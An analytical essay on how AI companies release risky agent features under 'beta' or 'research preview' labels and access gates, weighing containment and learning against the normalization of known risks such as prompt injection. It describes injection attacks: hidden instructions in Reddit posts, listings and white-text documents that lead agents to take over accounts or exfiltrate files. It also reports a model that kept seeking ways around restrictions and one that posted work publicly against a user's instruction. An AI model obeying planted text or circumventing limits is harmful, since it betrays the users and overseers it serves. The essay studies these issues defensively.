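# Beta, research preview and developer-only labels as a way of releasing risky AI capabilities

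## What preview labels and access gates are

On January 23, 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an AI system that uses its own web browser for tasks such as filling in forms and ordering groceries. OpenAI called it a "research preview" in its announcement, *Introducing Operator* (2025), and offered it only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States.

AI companies release many risky capabilities under a label, such as "beta", "research preview", "experimental" or "for developers", that marks the product as unfinished. The label sets expectations but doesn't restrict who can use the product. Companies often also add a gate, which is a condition that a person has to meet before the feature works for them. Operator was labeled a "research preview", and its gates required users to have a Pro subscription and be in the United States.

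A company can use a preview label without an access gate, or the reverse. Google Cloud (2014), Google's computing service for businesses, opened its betas to every customer, so the beta label came with no gate. Google may limit its Maps products for developers to customers in certain countries or industries at any stage, including general availability, when a company offers a feature as finished.

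The labels also have no fixed meanings. In 2014 Google Cloud dropped "trusted tester", "limited preview" and "preview" as confusing, and adopted "alpha" and "beta". Six years later, in *And then there were two* (2020), it went back to "preview". Its definitions mostly concern support, not how much harm a feature could do. Customers who use a preview product get no contractual promise about reliability and no commitment of technical help, and the stage lasts about six months on average, according to Google Cloud. The label "beta" in Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) doesn't indicate potential harm either. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used it for an AI participant that joins video calls and takes notes. A few days earlier it had used the same label for tags that help businesses track spending by project, so customers can't tell from the label alone which feature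 deserves more caution.

### Kinds of gate

The simplest gate is a cap on the number of users, usually with a waitlist. Anthropic opened its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, to 1,000 people at first. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) explains that a gradual release leaves more time to find problems, and that a flaw that surfaces early may do less harm. A cap limits how many people get in but has little effect on who they are, except that a waitlist draws people keen enough to sign up, who may not resemble the later public. Google Cloud's "early access" stage is by invitation only and can require testers to sign a confidentiality agreement, which may restrict what they say about the faults they find.

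A price tier limits access to people who will pay. Operator's Pro plan cost $200 a month, according to *Introducing Operator* by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). That price keeps the number of users down, but it doesn't screen for technical skill or caution. It may even select people with more to lose, since someone who spends that much on an assistant probably has accounts worth connecting to it.

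Limiting a release to one country lets a company deal with one legal system at a time. The restriction gives the company no information about the individual user, and an agent available only to Americans still reads web pages written anywhere.

Some releases reach only programmers. An application programming interface, or API, lets other software send requests to a model on the company's servers, so the customer has to write code or employ someone who does. OpenAI offered its GPT-3 language model to approved users through an API and a web page. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) reports that, among the uses they proposed, OpenAI considered extracting keywords generally safe, banned spam, and judged social media posts case by case. A company can also put a smaller gate inside an API. Anthropic requires developers to add a dated line to their requests to use some beta features, so nobody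 switches them on by accident. It did this in August 2026 for an option that displays progress updates while Claude works. But the gate applies only to the developer, whose own customers may be numerous and may know nothing about programming. Those customers pass no gate unless the company also reviews the developer's app, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.

A settings switch is a weaker gate. The feature is opt-in, meaning it stays off until the user turns it on, as with ChatGPT's developer mode. This protects people who never look for the feature, but the only barrier for everyone else is their willingness to click. A name like "developer mode" suggests who should turn the feature on but doesn't restrict it to those people.

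In workplaces, an administrator often controls which features are available. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) mentions that organisations can decide which features people in their workspaces may use. This gate relies on the employer's judgement, which may be better informed than a single user's or may amount to a manager's wish to try something new. It doesn't apply to personal accounts, and employees whose mail the feature reads may have had no say in the decision.

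Vetting is the only one of these gates that examines the applicant directly. *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) describes two versions. In one, people ask for access and the developer approves them case by case. In the other, an organisation passes an audit and can then see everything at a given safety level. The paper also reports that, at the time, researchers deciding whether to share a model often just googled the person asking. By 2026 Anthropic was restricting a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, to organisations it had approved. Vetting filters on identity and stated purpose, which helps when the user might do harm. It helps much less when an outsider attacks the user, because an approved bank can receive the same hostile emails as anyone else.

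All of these gates let some unauthorized people through. Solaiman (2023) points out in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that a company cannot fully monitor whether users share their passwords or screens, though an imperfect gate still slows people down.

### Controls that usually come with a gate

A gate is rarely the only protection. Companies can also block whole categories of website. OpenAI trained Operator to decline some tasks, including banking transactions and decisions about job applications. Operator was supposed to ask for approval before a significant action, such as placing an order or sending an email, and it handed the browser back to the user to enter passwords or card numbers. It required close supervision on sensitive sites. A second AI model monitored the session and could pause it, while staff and automated systems looked for new kinds of attack. OpenAI could also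 revoke the access of people who repeatedly broke its rules.

Some of these controls are more reliable than others. Several are behaviours trained into the model, and these sometimes fail; OpenAI said only that Operator "should ask" for approval. A check in the surrounding software depends less on the model's judgement. OpenAI later added one called Safe Url, which it describes in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). When it detects that information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, it either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

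A company's ability to revoke access depends on where the model runs. Gipiškis and colleagues note that a company can easily update or shut down a system it hosts itself. It cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

### Agents and prompt injection

Operator is an agent, an AI system that takes actions, such as clicking, sending or deleting, as well as producing text. Most of the disputed launches involve agents. Their work requires reading a lot of material the user did not write, including web pages, emails and reviews. This exposes them to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in that material to make the AI act against its user's wishes.

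OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks an agent to research apartments. An advertiser has planted text in one listing to persuade AI systems that they must choose it, whatever the user prefers. If the trick works, the agent recommends a worse apartment. That harm is small, but a stranger could do far more by steering an agent with access to email or payments.

The weakness comes from how language models work. A model takes in the user's request and the text of the web page together and predicts what should come next. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the technology does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. Developers can train a model to favour the user's instructions, or mark outside text as untrusted, but the model still has no built-in boundary between the two. The agency therefore thinks it very possible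 that these attacks will never be fully prevented, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. By contrast, it says, engineers can stop SQL injection, an older method of slipping commands into a database. OpenAI also calls prompt injection a long-term challenge. If that is right, a company that kept its preview label until the flaw was gone might keep it forever, so in practice it would have to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and for whom.

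Testers measure that risk with an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that make the system do what the attacker wants. In 2025, outside researchers reported an email attack on ChatGPT that worked 50% of the time in testing. That rate is for one attack combined with one user request. A rate for a whole product is an average over the attacks the testers chose, but a real attacker can pick the most effective one and keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, so an attack with a 1% success rate has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts.

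A rough sum shows where the various protections act. The expected number of successful attacks during a release is about

*N* × *m* × *p*

where *N* is the number of users, *m* is the number of hostile pages or messages that an average user's agent reads, and *p* is the attack success rate. Gates reduce *N*. Blocking risky sites reduces *m*, and better training or monitoring reduces *p*. Limits on what the agent may do reduce the damage from each success. A cap on numbers therefore protects the people it keeps out, and by itself does nothing for those it lets in.

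The value of *m* can also change as a product grows, because a larger audience is a more attractive target. In November 2025 OpenAI had not yet seen significant adoption of prompt injection by attackers, but it expected them to put serious effort into it. A preview that attracts few attacks may therefore be weak evidence of how safe the product will be once it is popular.

### Where the practice comes from

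Software companies have long tested unfinished programs in stages, first among their own staff (alpha) and then with outside users (beta). Web services prolonged the second stage. In a 2005 essay the publisher Tim O'Reilly described "the perpetual beta", in which a company treats its users as co-developers and adds features monthly, weekly or even daily. He wrote that services such as Gmail might carry a "Beta" logo for years, and Gmail did so until 2009. By then more than 1.75 million companies used Google's office applications, and a Google product director admitted to having had no consistent definition of beta, as The Next Web reported. The companies O'Reilly described watched their users closely to learn which features people adopted, but learning about safety requires different measurements.

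GPT-2, a text-generating model from OpenAI, was an early example of staged release, in which a developer releases stronger versions in steps and leaves time between them to study the effects. OpenAI built the model in four sizes and released the weakest first because it feared that people would use GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It released a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) in February 2019, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that during those nine months OpenAI monitored online forums, researched ways to detect machine-written text and worked with four universities and institutes under contract.

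The monitoring found discussion of misuse but very little action. Discussion had declined by mid-May, and participants showed little technical understanding. OpenAI concluded that less skilled attackers were a less immediate threat than it had thought. Partners at Cornell University studied how well people could detect the generated text and found diminishing returns to model size. These findings were useful, but Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that states and sophisticated criminals are hard to observe and that silence on public forums does not rule them out. The delay's effect also depended on what others did. Students at Brown University published a similar model in August, while OpenAI was still withholding its largest one.

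OpenAI released GPT-2 in progressively stronger versions that anyone could download, whereas it limited who could use Operator. In 2019, Ovadya and Whittlestone had already treated what to release, when, and to whom as separate decisions.

Shevlane argues that controlling use works better than withholding information. Under "structured access", people can use a model without receiving a copy, so the company can set rules, watch for violations and withdraw a capability that proves harmful. Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as an example because users could modify their copies and because the smaller models were worse at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones. One objection is that structured access concentrates power in a company with a commercial interest in selling the service. Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies could set the standards for access. That answer is weaker where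 the company alone decides when to widen a preview.

Solaiman arranges the options on a gradient with six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted by the developer, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open. More open systems are easier for outsiders to study and harder for the developer to control. Developers can also gate access at several of these levels. OpenAI hosted Operator and gated access to it, so the company could admit more users without releasing the model. Stability AI first offered hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to release the model later, but the model leaked after 12 days.

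### The claims in dispute

Supporters of preview releases claim that gates limit exposure, so fewer people encounter a flaw before the company has dealt with it. They also claim that the company learns things about safety from a gated release that internal testing would have missed, in time to act before letting more people in. Critics claim that the labels make risk routine, because after a product has been labelled a preview for long enough without a disaster, its makers and users stop treating a known flaw as a reason to wait. All three claims could be true of the same product, since a gate may work well in the first month even if the label has dulled people's caution by the twelfth.

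## The case for releasing a risky feature early to a limited group

OpenAI calls its general release policy "iterative deployment". It releases a system, watches how people use it and adjusts its safeguards in response. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, which dates from March 2025 or shortly before, explains why. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at every cognitive task, to arrive in a sudden jump. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so it believes the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It also wants to give society time to adapt and to get the benefits to people.

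OpenAI's chief executive still supported the policy a year later. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called it "one of the most important things we've figured out", though not the company's only safety strategy, and traced it to the staged release of GPT-2. In the 2025 statement, OpenAI had instead attributed its caution over GPT-2 to the outlook it had since given up. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who was involved in the GPT-2 release, objected to the statement's account of it. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports that his larger complaint was about the burden of proof, because he thought the statement treated concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. The term "iterative deployment" could describe a company that releases products to learn from them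 and demands evidence of safety before each wider step, or one that keeps going until someone demonstrates a danger.

The policy doesn't necessarily restrict access, either. Nolan points out that OpenAI never mentions "staged deployment", in which a small group of testers gets a model before a larger one, in its statement, though OpenAI does say it may limit especially risky future models to trusted users or constrained environments. The case for a limited preview therefore rests on more specific arguments about timing, realism, containment and choice. The companies have stated the first three fairly directly, but the argument about choice has to be pieced together from scattered remarks.

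### Timing

On October 22, 2024, Anthropic released "computer use" to developers as a public beta. The feature lets Claude operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. Access was limited mainly by the need to write code. Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer work on which people generally score 70–75%. While Anthropic was recording demonstrations for the launch, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) describes the feature as experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone", and encourages developers to start with low-risk tasks.

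Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains why the company released computer use early. Anthropic sorts its models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at the higher levels. Claude remained at Level 2 with computer use added. Levels 3 and 4 are for models that present catastrophic risks, which computer use might make worse. Anthropic judged it "likely better" to introduce the feature at Level 2, and start work on its safety problems then, than to first add it to a much more dangerous model.

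The argument for early release holds only if models will become more dangerous and companies will give them control of computers anyway. A weak model's problems must also resemble those of a strong one, and the company must use the extra time to fix them.

The danger did grow. In January 2025, OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) rated the browser agent "Low" for cybersecurity and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. Six months later, the company treated Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes this as a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra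 could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The claim that computer use was coming anyway is more convincing for the industry than for Anthropic alone, since Anthropic could have left the feature out of its later models. OpenAI launched Operator three months after Anthropic's beta.

It is less certain that lessons from one model carry over to the next. OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time, and that some of OpenAI's systems might differ a lot from their predecessors. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a change. Earlier models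 usually stopped when they met a restriction, but one built for long tasks often kept looking for a way around it. Studying the earlier models would not have taught OpenAI much about this behavior.

Anthropic named prompt injection as a concern in 2024. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against direct attacks but did worse when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. Nearly two years after the early warning, the industry had reduced the problem but not removed it.

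If the timing argument is right, attack success rates should fall from one model to the next, and they should do so before companies connect agents to more valuable accounts or run them on more capable models. If the safety work lags behind, releasing early only exposes people to the risks sooner.

The argument is about when to release a feature and has little bearing on how many people should get it. A trial with a few hundred developers would also have given Anthropic an early start. The argument also depends on low stakes, so it weakens as models improve. A company can't use it to justify putting the same "beta" label on a far more capable model two years later.

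### Realism

OpenAI tested Operator in two rounds before launch. Staff first tried the model without safeguards, under instructions to step in before it could do real harm. The company then added some protections and gave access to outside testers in twenty countries. It advised them to avoid tasks that could cause real-world harm, so they sometimes built mock websites, databases or emails to demonstrate an attack. OpenAI acknowledged that the testers' findings might therefore miss the worst real-world risks. It concluded that it should start with a limited group of users, whose activity it could monitor closely while it strengthened the safeguards.

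Real users also phrase requests in ways that testers don't think of. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), a research post about the model behind Operator, reports that the model succeeded in three out of ten attempts when asked to find a London concert hall for a particular day. The model succeeded in eight when the request gave the exact hours and suggested checking the site's filters.

A preview capped at 1,000 users can also be large enough to expose rare failures, which is a reason to prefer it to an open one. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 tasks. A test of 100 tasks has about a 1% chance of producing the mistake, whereas 1,000 users who run 30 tasks each have about a 95% chance of producing it at least once, though someone still has to notice it.

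A preview can add a lot to OpenAI's own measurements. The company ran the model without safeguards on 100 requests like those it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. It made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes, but the other five were partly irreversible or possibly severe. In those five cases, the model sent an email to the wrong person, ordered the wrong food, put the wrong date on a reminder to take medication and twice removed email labels in bulk. With a sample this small, the true rate of serious errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

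The main remedy was to have Operator ask the user for confirmation, which OpenAI says cut the risk from mistakes by approximately 90%. In a separate test of 607 tasks, the model asked in 92% of the cases that needed it, so it failed to ask in about one in twelve. This kind of test also doesn't show how carefully people will read the requests once they have seen fifty of them, which a company can learn only from real use.

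OpenAI collected 31 prompt injection scenarios that had fooled older versions of the model. The model was susceptible in 62% of them with no protection and in 47% when OpenAI added warnings to its instructions. The final, specially trained model was susceptible in 23%. Staff reviewed the remaining cases by hand and found only one truly concerning, which the monitoring model caught. That monitor detected 99% of 77 attacks from testing sessions and raised a false alarm on 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens, or about one in 300. All of these attacks were known before launch, and OpenAI expected attackers to come up with new ones.

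OpenAI reported a clearer success for this approach in July 2026. During limited use inside the company, a model built for long tasks behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had not picked up. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that reviews whole sessions, and then restored limited access. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is good evidence that real work exposes failures that tests miss, but weaker evidence that customers have to be the ones who find them, since the trial took place inside OpenAI and needed no public label.

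OpenAI told Operator's testers to avoid tasks that could do real harm, then offered the agent to subscribers who would naturally use it with their real mailboxes. Testing had improved the safeguards those subscribers received, but OpenAI could have made the testing more like real use before the release, for instance by paying testers to use the agent on their own accounts and covering any losses.

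For this argument to hold, a preview should reveal specific failures that the company missed in testing and that lead it to change a test or safeguard. Reports of heavy use or better task completion wouldn't be enough, because a company can collect them without learning anything about safety. The company also needs participants whose tasks resemble those of the later public, and a way to see what goes wrong for them, neither of which the "research preview" label provides.

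### Containment

OpenAI said it was "starting small" with Operator, and that it would widen access once it was "confident in its safety and usability at scale". Serious mistakes and successful attacks both grow in proportion to the number of users. Suppose that confirmations prevent 90% of serious errors, though OpenAI doesn't give this breakdown. The rate then drops from five in 100 tasks to one in 200. If each user runs 100 tasks, 1,000 users would still experience about 500 serious errors, and a million users about 500,000. On these assumptions, limiting access to 1,000 users instead of a million reduces serious errors by a factor of 1,000, far more than the tenfold reduction from confirmations.

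Releasing an agent to a small group first may also give the company time to block new attacks before most users get access. After testers found new attacks in one session, OpenAI raised its monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day. For threats found after launch, it planned to update the monitor within hours.

The case for early limited release assumes that the harm stays with the few people who have access, that the company can see it and that someone can undo it. Revoking access prevents further mistakes but doesn't recall an email that has already been sent. Having few users also doesn't guarantee a small effect. In OpenAI's 2026 internal trial, the model posted work on a public website after a user told it to share the results only inside the company.

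The number of accounts with access can also be a poor measure of exposure. In March 2025, OpenAI offered Operator's model through its API, under the name "computer-use-preview", to selected developers in its higher usage tiers. Access was fairly limited, but the limits didn't apply to the developers' own customers. The model could also now work outside a browser, where OpenAI warned that a successful prompt injection could do more damage and people could commit spam or fraud at greater volume. The company recommended human oversight and isolated environments, and left it to developers to follow that advice.

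Under a working containment policy, access would widen only after failure rates had fallen. OpenAI's published figures allow an early check. On July 17, 2025, it folded Operator into ChatGPT agent, which it expected to reach more users. In a test based on attacks that red teamers had found, the new agent ignored the planted instructions 95% of the time, compared with 82% for the original Operator and 89% for a later version built on OpenAI's o3 model. Other attacks tried to make the agent fetch private data and send it out. The new agent resisted 67% of these, compared with 58% for the original Operator and 75% for the o3 version. When the private data was already in the conversation, the new agent scored 78% and the o3 version 80%. These tests covered the model alone, without the monitors and other protections around it. OpenAI therefore widened access with a model that resisted injection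 better than the one it had launched in January, but did worse than the o3 version on both tests involving private data.

The new agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the relevant cases, about the same as the two versions of Operator (90.8% and 92.1%), although OpenAI considers the new figure an underestimate. OpenAI also reported rates of 99.9% or 100% for three especially important kinds of action, including financial transactions. The phrase "confident in its safety" could refer to any of these numbers, because OpenAI hadn't said in advance which ones had to improve or by how much.

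The argument that a limited release contains harm depends more than the other arguments on strict limits on access, because a label alone deters few people. A cap on users, such as the 1,000 places in the first trial of Claude for Chrome, limits the damage for as long as the company keeps it.

### Choice

People differ in how much risk they will accept. Someone who finds a mouse painful to use may gain far more from a browser agent than someone who saves two minutes on a grocery order, and so might sensibly accept a chance of error that the other would refuse. An optional preview lets each of them decide.

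Altman comes close to this argument when he writes that OpenAI wants to give users "the autonomy they need and allow as much as we reasonably can". But in the same passage he commits the company to being cautious when it is uncertain and relaxing its limits as evidence comes in. Taken strictly, that would put the tightest limits on the newest features, which the company knows least about. Anthropic relied on choice in a more practical way, by warning participants in the computer use beta about prompt injection, telling them to take precautions and giving developers further guidance on how. A programmer can plausibly follow such guidance by running the agent on a spare machine, but many ordinary subscribers can't.

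Choice is also the only one of the four arguments that a label could do much to support, because a label can inform people, if it is a good one. The label "research preview" indicates that a product is unfinished, but not that the agent made five serious errors in 100 tasks before safeguards, or that the trained model still failed in 23% of a set of known attacks. OpenAI published those figures, but in a long technical document that a subscriber would have to find and read.

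Users who accept a feature's risks can consent only for themselves. OpenAI defines a model mistake as one that harms "the user or others", and an email sent to the wrong address can expose private information about people who never saw the label or went through the steps to get access. The argument from consent is therefore stronger for a feature that can only waste its user's own money than for one that reads a shared mailbox.

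Even at launch, Operator refused banking transactions for all users, including those who would have accepted the risk, and it paused on sensitive sites whenever the user stopped watching. These limits fit the containment argument better than the argument from consent, and they suggest that OpenAI didn't regard consent as sufficient for the most serious harms.

If users are really choosing, most of those who turn a feature on should be able to say what could go wrong and should take precautions, such as keeping the agent away from their bank accounts. They should also be able to decline with little downside and keep the features they already rely on. Low refusal rates wouldn't show whether users are really choosing, because people who understand a risk and people who click past a warning both end up with the feature switched on.

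## The case that preview labels make known risks routine

### A flaw in the design

The case for a limited preview depends on early users finding problems that the company can then fix. Simon Willison doubts that prompt injection is such a problem. In August 2025 the security team at Brave, a browser company, published an attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. The attacker puts instructions in a Reddit post. When a Comet user asks for a summary of the thread, the agent can open another tab, find the user's email address, start an account recovery and take the code from the user's Gmail. Perplexity released fixes, but Brave later confirmed that the vulnerability remained.

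Brave suggested that a browser should keep the user's instructions clearly separate from the contents of the page. Willison (2025), in *Agentic Browser Security*, replied that nobody knows how to do this, because both reach the model as one stream of text. Willison had seen no convincing solution after nearly three years of attempts, and strongly expected that the whole idea of an agentic browser extension was "fatally flawed".

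If Willison is right, a beta will help less with prompt injection than with ordinary software bugs. An engineer can fix a reported bug so that the same input stops causing trouble, but a report of a prompt injection lets the company block only one technique. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, 2026) points out that a model might reject a malicious instruction in plain text but accept it as a picture made of typed characters or on a billboard in a photograph. After a year of reports, the company could have blocked many techniques and still have little idea how many remain.

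Anthropic announced Claude for Chrome the day after Willison's post. It had tested the extension with 123 attacks in "autonomous mode", where Claude acts without human intervention, and new safeguards had cut the success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". If attempts at that rate were independent, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is about 70%. Anthropic said it didn't recommend this mode. By default, users decide which sites Claude can visit, and Claude asks before it publishes, buys or shares personal data. Willison thought this was the most open-eyed approach so far but still expected it to fail.

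Anthropic and Willison disagree about how much protection is enough. Anthropic compares prompt injection to phishing, which people live with, and on that view a falling rate of successful attacks is progress. Willison doesn't see how releasing such a product could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. Few products that connect to the internet would meet that standard, but it makes more sense for an agent with access to someone's email, because a single successful attack may be enough to take over their other accounts.

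Other security specialists agree about the problem, though not always about the conclusion. Willison reports in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that Brave's team called prompt injection "a systemic challenge facing the entire category" of AI browsers. Brave was nonetheless building its own agent. Eric Rescorla (ekr, 2026) writes in a draft on AI security policy that nobody yet knows how to secure agentic AI systems completely.

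Willison does consider one research design, CaMeL, credible. It keeps the model that reads outside text from deciding what the agent does. In August, Willison (2026) also agreed with security researcher Johann Rehberger that an agent at risk of attack is safe only in a sandbox, a closed environment with limited network access and no passwords or keys inside. Rehberger had tested Claude with an automatic check on its commands. The check let Claude start a malicious program and then, in a few runs, blocked Claude's attempt to stop it. A company can build a sandbox before launch and doesn't need a preview to learn that one is necessary. But a sandbox suits a coding agent better than a browser agent, which is useful largely because it can access its owner's accounts.

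### Who has to watch for attacks

In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, a research preview of a general-purpose agent for people who don't program. Its help page advised users to keep financial documents and other sensitive files away from Claude, to limit it to trusted sites, and to monitor it for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, thought it unfair to ask non-programmers to watch for such actions.

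Two days after the launch, the security company PromptArmor agreed in a post that demonstrated an attack through a flaw Anthropic had acknowledged but not fixed. The post, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, also points to a conflict in Anthropic's advice, which warned people about sensitive files while encouraging them to let Cowork organise their desktops. The attack's instructions were in white one-point type on a white page, so a user who opened the document would have seen nothing wrong.

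Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic replied that users choose which folders and connected services Claude can see. Anthropic also said that the whole industry was still working on agent safety and that Cowork would improve rapidly. Willison credited Anthropic for honest warnings and for running Cowork in a sandbox by default, which was more than he did with his own coding agent.

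Users can follow some of the help page's advice, such as keeping tax records out of a folder, without knowing what prompt injection is. Recognising a suspicious action is harder, because the user has to know which commands an agent would normally run for a given task. Anthropic had already asked this of people using an earlier feature. *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger's account on Embrace The Red of a flaw in that feature, quotes documentation that told users to monitor Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly.

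Willison describes Cowork as more or less Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, with a less intimidating interface and a sandbox already set up. Anthropic had therefore taken a tool that mostly attracted people who could read its commands and offered it to people who couldn't. The sandbox made up for some of their lack of expertise, but they still needed that expertise to follow the advice to watch for suspicious actions.

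### Competition

Supporters of early release argue that companies will eventually give models control of computers, so they should start working on the safety problems now. The same belief can also make waiting seem pointless. If a rival is going to launch anyway, a company that delays its launch because of prompt injection loses customers without making the public much safer. It can instead launch under a preview label and defend the decision by saying that it never called the product finished.

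Some launches fit this account. Operator followed soon after Anthropic's computer use beta, and when Cowork appeared, Willison said he would be very surprised if Google and OpenAI didn't follow with their own versions. Anthropic at first limited Cowork to subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month, then opened the preview to its $20 plan four days later, two days after PromptArmor's post. OpenAI launched a browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025. In the announcement, it mostly referred readers to an older product's system card for the browser's defences against prompt injection. *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025) describes the fuller explanation that the company's security chief gave shortly afterwards.

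None of this proves that competition set the dates. Anthropic may have already planned the wider Cowork release, and four days may have been enough to confirm that its servers could handle the demand, though hardly enough to learn much about attacks. The dates also don't show that any of these companies would have waited without a preview label.

Companies usually reply that they use previews to learn. In *Preparing for what’s next* (2025), Microsoft makes this argument for the experimental agent features in Windows, promising to gather feedback during the preview and "make adjustments in line with our privacy and security commitments". The promise is reasonable, but it would be easier to hold Microsoft to it if the company had named a finding that would delay the wider release.

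### How NASA came to accept a known flaw

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 with a flaw its engineers had known about for years. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she found that NASA had a clear procedure for launch decisions and consistently followed it, though she had expected to find managers breaking the rules.

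The flaw was in the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping between the segments of the booster rockets. The design allowed for no erosion of these seals. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), engineers analysed the damage after the first incident, concluded that the shuttle could tolerate it, and carried on flying. When erosion recurred, they took it as a sign that the seals were behaving as predicted, and they judged each new case against the damage they had already accepted, not against the original design. The board compares this growing body of experience to "an elastic waistband", because it stretched to fit larger and larger deviations.

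The warnings were easy to explain away. Vaughan recounts in *System Effects* that a flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which persuaded engineers that they had fixed the problem. Some incidents seemed too unusual to happen again. In January 1985, after three nights of unprecedented cold on the launch pad, hot gas eroded the first O-ring in a joint and reached the second. Engineers knew that they needed better data on temperature, but such cold was rare in Florida, so the work remained a low priority. Meanwhile, ordinary erosion had become so frequent that nobody found it alarming.

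NASA also moved the joint from its most serious risk category, Criticality 1, to a lower one, assuming that the second O-ring would hold if the first failed. In the month before the accident, it marked the problem closed in its reporting system. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. It was 36°F at liftoff the next morning, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

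NASA did ground the shuttle for faults that plainly threatened it, such as a cracked fuel duct. The danger from the O-rings was less clear, and the agency needed to keep to its schedule to get its annual funding from Congress. Vaughan calls this a "culture of production". The senior officials who reviewed each launch also relied on the project teams for information, so they tended to approve what those teams had already accepted. NASA's safety office depended on the agency for its budget.

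In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of accepting damage from foam that broke off the fuel tank. The board that investigated the accident found the same pattern of decisions as before the loss of Challenger. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that makes this comparison, so the finding supports her theory less than it might seem to.

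### How well the comparison fits AI products

Rehberger argues that AI companies are repeating this pattern. Language models don't reliably follow instructions, especially when an attacker supplies some of the text, yet companies let their output trigger consequential actions. Usually nothing goes wrong. Over time the companies relax or drop human oversight because "it worked last time", and they take the lack of a successful attack as proof of good security. Willison (2025) endorses the argument in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* and admits to the same habit. He runs coding agents with almost complete control of his computer and feels a little safer each time they do no damage.

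In his January 2026 post *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents within a year. The worst version would be a worm that used prompt injection to infect programmers' machines and then spread through the software packages they publish. He conceded that he predicts a headline-grabbing attack every six months and that it hasn't happened. That record should count somewhat against the theory, because if every quiet year is treated as more normalization, no amount of safe use could show that the critics were wrong.

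Vaughan is more careful about such comparisons, writing in *NASA Revisited* (2006) that how far two things resemble each other "is an empirical question". The most obvious difference here favours the companies, because NASA treated an experimental vehicle as operational, whereas a company that calls its product a research preview says openly that it is unfinished. But after Challenger, NASA repeatedly said in public that the shuttle was experimental and always would be. Budget cuts and the schedule for the International Space Station pushed the agency back into treating the shuttle as operational, and then it lost Columbia.

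The companies also recognize the danger of their flaw more clearly than NASA recognized the danger of the O-rings. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Challenger commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette. The Columbia board thought this unfair, because a person playing roulette knows that death may be imminent, while NASA's managers sincerely thought the launches were safe. A company that publishes an 11.2% attack success rate can't have overlooked the danger. It may be taking a deliberate risk, which calls for a different criticism, particularly when its customers bear most of the loss. Normalization better describes what may happen later, if its staff stop finding the figure shocking or its customers stop reading the warnings.

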